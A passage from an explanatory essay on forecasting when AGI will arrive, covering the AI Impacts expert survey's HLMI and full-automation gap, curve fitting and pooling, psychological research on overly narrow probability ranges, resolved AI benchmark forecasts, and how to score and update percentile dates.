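Grace and colleagues are more cautious and say they don't know what caused the gap. Only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume no major disruption to science, but this difference can't account for much. The average chance within 20 years was 35% for HLMI and 12% for FAOL. To explain the gap, respondents would have to see a roughly 65% chance that a disruption would stop AI that would otherwise have arrived, and few are likely to have meant that.

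The earlier questions are a more plausible cause. Before forecasting FAOL, respondents forecast the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then named a job they thought would be among the last to be automated. These questions may have made them think about the hardest cases. The word "task" may also suggest something short and well defined, whereas a surgeon or a manager has responsibilities that are difficult to write down. Some respondents may have pictured tasks as mental work and jobs as including physical work, or thought about when employers would actually replace people, despite the instruction not to.

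Some of these explanations involve only wording, while others mean that respondents had two different events in mind. Asking the same people about both milestones, in random order, would help distinguish between these explanations. If most people corrected their answers once they saw the questions together, the gap would look like a framing effect. If they kept a gap of decades and could explain it, they would be forecasting FAOL as a separate event.

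The choice matters because most readers see only the earlier date. Adamczewski checked 20 publications that cited the 2023 survey and found that six reported only HLMI, one reported both HLMI and FAOL, and 13 reported neither. Grace (2022) had already described her own headline HLMI figure as "biasedly" leaving out the FAOL answers.

### From three answers to a curve

Each respondent gives only three points, so the published dates depend on how AI Impacts turns those points into curves. It fits a gamma distribution, a curve that starts at zero and has a long late tail, to each person's answers. For a respondent who gives probability pᵢ for year tᵢ, it chooses the curve F that minimizes the sum of (pᵢ − F(tᵢ))² over the three points. AI Impacts then averages everyone's probabilities for each year and reads the 10% and 50% dates off the average curve. Converting answers into curves lets it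 combine answers from people who gave years with answers from people who gave probabilities.

A gamma curve has two adjustable numbers, so it can pass exactly through two points but usually not three. Adamczewski found that more than 15% of the fits were extremely poor. In the worst cases, the curve matched two of the points and missed the third, which was always the 10% or the 90% point. One person gave a 90% chance within 150 years, and the fitted curve gave 99.98%. By squared error, this is no worse than changing 50% to 60%, but it cuts the chance of a later arrival from 1 in 10 to about 1 in 5,000.

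The poor fits hardly affect the combined forecast. The average barely moved when Adamczewski tried a penalty that is harsher on errors near 0% and 100%, or when he used curves that pass through all three points. He suggests that the many acceptable fits outweigh the bad ones, but says he doesn't fully understand why the effect is so small. The poor fits are therefore more a reason to distrust an individual's fitted 10% or 90% date than to distrust the survey's average.

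Fitting a curve matters more for dates beyond those in the question. People who gave probabilities for FAOL were asked about the next 50 years at most, and their median chance by then was 10%, so their contribution to a 50% date of 2116 comes from the shape of the curve. A gamma curve also eventually reaches 100%, so it turns "probably never" into "very late". With this method, Adamczewski's 80% date for FAOL is 2843, which suggests that the survey can't measure that date.

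### Whether to pool the milestones

Adamczewski prefers to combine HLMI and FAOL into one forecast, weighting them equally. He also uses his exact-fitting curves and takes the median probability for each year instead of the mean.

| Method | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, gamma curves, mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, gamma curves, mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both, exact-fitting curves, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

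Adamczewski's 50% date for FAOL differs slightly from the published 2116. His pooled 80% date is unexpectedly earlier than the 80% date for either milestone alone. This happens because he switched from the mean to the median; pooling alone can't cause it, since an average of two curves always lies between them. By 2100, FAOL answers form one cluster near 0% and another near 100%. The mean rises gradually as people move from the lower cluster to the upper one, but the median can jump once slightly more than half of them are in the upper one. The median curve is therefore steeper, and its range is narrower because it leaves out much of the disagreement between people. Adamczewski has very low confidence that the median is an improvement.

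His advice on reporting is more persuasive. He recommends replacing the single median with two points, such as a 20% chance that full automation is feasible by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103, and showing how much experts disagree. A quarter of them gave it less than a 1% chance of being feasible by 2048, and another quarter gave it more than 60%. His shortest version, that full automation is most likely to become feasible between 2048 and 2103, omits too much because it leaves out the one in five chance of an earlier date.

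Adamczewski argues for pooling on practical grounds. He expects readers to remember one number and, if AI Impacts publishes two, to pick the one that suits them. He also points out that AI Impacts already pools the two forms of the question, so anyone who objects to pooling on principle should object to that too.

The year and probability forms of the question ask about the same event, so a compromise between them is still a forecast of that event. But HLMI and FAOL may be different events in respondents' minds, in which case 2073 is a forecast of neither. That date also depends on weighting the two equally, which nothing in the answers supports. Pooling also makes the range harder to interpret, because part of its width comes from wording rather than from disagreement or doubt about AI. Adamczewski concedes that a purist might call expert opinion undefined or unstable instead of divided.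 Publishing results for each milestone and each form of the question side by side is less convenient, but it gives readers a better idea of how firm the forecasts are.

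## Whether stated ranges are wide enough, and how they are tested and improved

A forecaster is well calibrated if things happen as often as she says they will. Her 80% ranges should contain the true answer about 80% of the time, with roughly 10% of answers falling below the range and 10% above it. Nobody can check this for AGI, because it will arrive at most once. But psychologists have tested people's ranges since the 1960s on quantities they could look up, and found that most people's ranges are far too narrow.

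Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa ran the best-known early experiments, on Harvard business students who already knew some decision analysis. Their paper, *A progress report on the training of probability assessors*, circulated as a draft in 1969. One group of students gave the 1st, 25th, 50th, 75th and 99th percentiles for a list of unknown quantities. Only 2% of the true values should have fallen outside the range from the 1st to the 99th percentile, but 46% did, according to *Calibration of Probabilities*, a 1976 review of this research by Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips. Another group gave "minimum possible" and "maximum possible" values, and 47% of the true values fell outside those.

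In *Overconfidence in interval estimates*, Soll and Klayman (2004) asked people to give ranges for facts such as the year of the first hot-air balloon flight. They found that the ranges were sometimes only 40% as wide as they needed to be. If the answers followed a bell curve, an 80% range that narrow would contain about 39% of them.

Expertise doesn't necessarily help. McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv (2008), in *Overconfidence in interval estimates: What does expertise buy you?*, asked IT professionals and university students about both the IT industry and the students' university. On their own subject, people's ranges were centred closer to the truth but were also narrower, and the two effects cancelled out. Past data don't necessarily help either. Lichtenstein and colleagues describe a 1973 study that gave 31 people extensive historical figures and asked, for example, where the consumer price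 index would stand at the end of 1970. Their 1%-to-99% ranges missed 42% of the answers. For 11 of the 14 questions, ranges running from the lowest to the highest past value would have contained every answer.

Some weather forecasters are an exception. In two experiments, their 75% ranges for the next day's high temperature contained the actual temperature 73% and 79% of the time. They had made such forecasts daily for years and soon learned how each one turned out. Nobody forecasting AGI can get this kind of practice.

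### Why ranges come out too narrow

Several expert-survey methods ask for the low and high ends of a range before the best guess, but there is little evidence that this order produces better ranges. It should help if ranges are too narrow because of anchoring, a proposed cause in which people start from a best guess and don't move far enough away from it. *Effect of confidence interval construction on judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Collins and colleagues, 2020) tried both orders and found no difference in calibration. In *Overconfidence in Estimation* (Block and Harper, 1991), stating a best guess first improved the ranges. In an experiment in Lichtenstein and colleagues' review, people's 1%-to-99% ranges missed 8% of the answers when they gave the middle three percentiles first and 16% when they gave the extremes first.

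A more convincing explanation for overly narrow ranges is that people base them on a few remembered cases. Suppose someone is estimating Burma's population and can recall the populations of three other Asian countries. She uses the smallest and largest as the ends of a range she feels certain about. If Burma is a typical Asian country, it is equally likely to rank first, second, third or fourth among the four, so it falls outside her range half the time. Hansson, Juslin and Winman (2003), in *Naïve Sampling and Format Dependence in Subjective Probability Calibration*, got the same result when they simulated this process with real population figures. They calculated that a 50% range based on four remembered cases would contain only about 34% of true values. Few past events resemble AGI, so anyone forecasting it has a small sample to draw on.

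People may also prefer an informative answer to a safe one. *The case for overconfidence is overstated*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of a dinner guest who says "between 5 and 8" instead of "5:30ish". The wider range is more likely to be right but much less useful. A reader objected that this explains everyday speech but doesn't excuse a narrow answer to someone who has asked for a 90% range. The objection seems right, but forecasters can still be tempted to give a narrow range, because an AGI range of 2028 to 2100 can look evasive even when it is honest.

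### What helps, and by how much

Instead of making the usual request for an 80% range, Soll and Klayman asked people separately for a number that the true value had a 90% chance of exceeding and a number that it had a 90% chance of falling below. This modestly reduced overconfidence. Forecasters who give 10% and 90% dates for AGI already answer in this form. In 2005, Karl Halvor Teigen and Magne Jørgensen got wider ranges by asking some people only for the low end and others only for the high end.

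People are less overconfident when they judge a ready-made range than when they produce one. Hansson and colleagues had 20 students give ranges for countries' populations and 20 others judge how likely those ranges were to contain the true figure. The judges were overconfident by only about ten percentage points, far less than the students who had made the ranges. Winman, Hansson and Juslin (2004), in *Subjective Probability Intervals*, also found that this method almost eliminated overconfidence. They turned it into a procedure that keeps widening or narrowing a range until the person's stated probability matches the target. But people went back to narrow ranges when they next had to produce their own. The fixed-years question in the AI Impacts surveys similarly asks people to judge dates that someone else has chosen.

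Haran, Moore and Morewedge (2010), in *A simple remedy for overprecision in judgment*, divided all the possible answers into bins and asked people to spread 100% across them. In one of their three experiments, 334 people estimated when twentieth-century US presidents were first elected. Ordinary 90% ranges averaged 18 years wide and contained the right answer 54% of the time, while ranges calculated from the bins averaged 36 years and contained it 77% of the time. People who had used bins also gave ordinary ranges afterwards that were about five years wider. In another experiment, though, people given twenty narrow bins produced narrower ranges than people given ten wide ones.

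The four-step question lets people choose their own confidence level. They give the lowest realistic value, the highest realistic value and a best guess, then estimate how likely the range is to contain the truth. Speirs-Bridge, Fidler and colleagues (2010), in *Reducing Overconfidence in the Interval Judgments of Experts*, tested it on 79 health experts and ecologists, whose 80% ranges contained 68% of the answers. The four-step question probably works better than asking for an 80% range directly, but the estimated advantage runs from almost nothing to a large effect.

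Feedback helps too. Alpert and Raiffa showed students their results, urged them to set their extreme percentiles further apart, and then gave them ten new questions. In another study reviewed by Lichtenstein and colleagues, 22 students practised over four sessions.

| Method | Stated confidence | Caught without it | Caught with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bins, Pittsburgh temperatures | 90% | 74% | 88% |
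| Bins, Washington temperatures | 90% | 29% | 74% |
| Bins, presidents' election years | 90% | 54% | 77% |
| Four-step question, experts | 80% | – | 68% |
| One round of feedback, Alpert and Raiffa | 98% | 61% | 77% |
| Three rounds of feedback, 22 students | 98% | 61% | 88% |

Only the first of these results is close to the stated confidence. Stretching every range by a fixed factor would be a simpler fix, but Lichtenstein and colleagues point out that the factor would have to come from questions as hard as the new ones, and that forecasters who expect the correction may start to allow for it. The psychologist Jon Baron, whose comments appear in *An idea for getting approximately calibrated 50 subjective probability ranges* (2025), doubts that any mathematical correction will work consistently.

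### A procedure for an AGI date

These findings suggest a routine that takes perhaps an hour:

1. Fix a definition of AGI, and decide whether the forecast allows for wars, regulation and deliberate slowdowns.
2. Write down several ways AGI could come much sooner than expected and several ways it could take far longer. This enlarges the sample of cases.
3. Spread 100 points over a few wide bins, including one for "after 2100 or never". For example: 10 points by the end of 2028, 25 for 2029–2032, 25 for 2033–2040, 20 for 2041–2060, 10 for 2061–2100 and 10 for later or never.
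4. Read off the dates. With these points, the 10% date is 2028, the median is 2037 and the 90% date is 2100.
5. Ask someone who hasn't seen the points how likely AGI is to arrive between those outer dates. An answer well below 80% is a reason to widen the range.
6. Compare bets. For the 10% date, imagine a prize for AGI arriving by the end of 2028, and an equal prize for drawing a red ball from a bag with 10 red balls in 100. Anyone who would rather bet on AGI should move the date earlier, and anyone who would rather draw from the bag should move it later. Repeat this with 50 red balls for the median and 90 for the 90% date. Both prizes should pay out at the same time and be worth the same in a world with or without AGI.

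The bets can reveal mistakes, such as a 10% date that the forecaster really thinks is 25% likely, but they may not cure overconfidence. Lichtenstein and colleagues describe a small study in which six people divided the possible values of each quantity into three parts that they considered equally likely, then chose among bets on those parts a few days later. People usually make the middle part too narrow, so it should have been a poor bet, but the six strongly preferred it. In another study, researchers urged 37 graduate students to check that their middle ranges held half of the probability, and most of the students narrowed them.

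Nobody knows how much this procedure would improve an AGI forecast, because the experiments used facts, temperatures and other quantities that researchers could soon check.

### AI forecasts that have come due

Some forecasts of AI progress over about a year have resolved. Epoch AI reviewed a survey in which 421 people, recruited mainly by the website AI Digest, forecast how far AI would get by the end of 2025. Half of them expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030.

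| Question | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems; 1 = human experts) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software issues) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
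| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.6% |

The medians were about right on benchmarks overall, with the largest miss on Cybench. The revenue forecast was about half the actual figure. The question quoted an outdated starting figure, but Epoch AI calculates that tripling the correct one would still have given only $19.2 billion.

None of this tests whether anyone's range was wide enough. Two people could have given the same poor median of $16 billion, but an 80% range of $8 billion to $35 billion was adequate, while one of $12 billion to $20 billion was overconfident. A median is probably biased if outcomes keep landing on the same side of it, and a range is probably too narrow if outcomes often land outside it, on either side. Four of the five benchmark scores came in above the median, which is weak evidence of bias because five coin tosses produce at least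 four heads about 19% of the time.

The LEAP panel's forecasts show clearer signs of a median that is too low. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a survey from November and December 2025 in which experts forecast the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a coding benchmark. The median was 14% for 2026 and 33% for the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on the problems from one quarter of 2025. A reader pointed out that this set had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. Earlier models had solved only one each, but three different problems between them, so the jump in ability was smaller than it looked. The score still counts towards the question, so forecasters should have allowed for a lucky result on one set.

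A newer LEAP forecast looked low almost immediately. In April and May 2026, experts forecast how long a software task AI could complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert would need. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, the Forecasting Research Institute reported. The institute had also found that experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on three older benchmarks.

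Repeated surprises in one direction are a reason to move some probability earlier, especially for forecasters who thought early arrival very unlikely, as Cotra's 2020 model did. They are much weaker evidence about the 90% date, which depends on obstacles that one-year forecasts don't test. In the 2025 survey, people who expected HLMI by 2030 and people who expected it later were about equally accurate. A group's accurate benchmark forecasts are therefore weak evidence for its median HLMI date, although the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* observes that such forecasts from a group with a median of 2030 would "naively" suggest that HLMI is on track for 2030. Two people can agree on next year's benchmark scores and still disagree by decades about how long HLMI will take after that.

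### Scoring the three dates

Quantile loss scores each percentile date separately once the event has happened. If the event comes in year x and a forecaster gave year y for probability q, her penalty is:

- q(x − y) if x is at or after y;
- (1 − q)(y − x) if x is before y.

A lower total is better. Take forecaster A, with dates of 2028, 2031 and 2036, and forecaster B, with 2028, 2040 and 2100.

| Arrival | Forecaster | 10% date | 50% date | 90% date | Total |
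|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2033 | A | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 1.8 |
| 2033 | B | 0.5 | 3.5 | 6.7 | 10.7 |
| 2060 | A | 3.2 | 14.5 | 21.6 | 39.3 |
| 2060 | B | 3.2 | 10.0 | 4.0 | 17.2 |

B's wide range makes her do better than A if AGI arrives after about 2039 but worse if it arrives earlier, so widening a range without good reason doesn't help.

Under quantile loss, a forecaster expects the lowest penalty when she gives her true percentile dates. Moving y one year later adds 1 − q to the penalty if the event has already happened by then, and subtracts q if it hasn't. The expected increase and decrease are equal when (1 − q)F(y) = q(1 − F(y)), which means F(y) = q. Metaculus's logarithmic rule also rewards honesty, but it requires a whole curve instead of three dates. If AGI never arrives, nobody gets a final score, and A's penalty keeps growing by 1.5 points for every year after 2036.

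### What one arrival, or one missed date, can show

Suppose a reader thinks it equally likely that a forecaster's 80% ranges contain 80% of outcomes or only 50%. If AGI arrives inside her range, the chance that she is well calibrated rises from 50% to 62%. If it arrives outside, the chance falls to 29%. Asking more people about AGI doesn't resolve this uncertainty, because there would still be only one arrival date to check their ranges against. Measuring calibration takes many separate questions, and even with 20, a well-calibrated forecaster's 80% ranges would usually contain anywhere from 13 to 19 of the outcomes.

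Consistency, unlike calibration, can be checked right away. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) reports on a 2022 tournament in which superforecasters gave a 5% date of 2035, a median of 2060 and a 95% date of 2120 for an advanced AI system. In a follow-up survey, their median chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in at least one year was 3.8% by 2070 but 3% by 2100. These answers are inconsistent, because an event can't be less likely to happen by 2100 than by 2070.

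A 10% date that passes without AGI is weak evidence against the forecast, because a calibrated forecaster sees this nine times in ten. Suppose a reader starts out thinking it equally likely that the real chance of AGI by that date was 10%, as forecast, or only 2%. The date had a 90% chance of passing without AGI in the first case and 98% in the second, so when it does, the probability that the forecast was too high rises only from 50% to 52%. Samotsvety's average 10% date and the one Cotra gave in 2022 both fall in 2026. If that year ends without AGI by their definitions, it shouldn't count as two failures, since both forecasts were about nearly the same event. Even with forecasts of 20 unrelated events, a perfectly calibrated forecaster would have about a 12% chance of seeing every 10% date pass uneventfully.

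The forecaster should still update her dates. If her 10% date passes without the event, her new median is the old 55th percentile, because half of the remaining 90% lies on each side of it. If she gave 10% by the end of 2028, 50% by the end of 2035 and 90% by the end of 2070, her median moves from the end of 2035 to the spring of 2040, assuming her probability is spread evenly between her last two dates. Her median can therefore move by more than four years without her changing her mind about how AI works.
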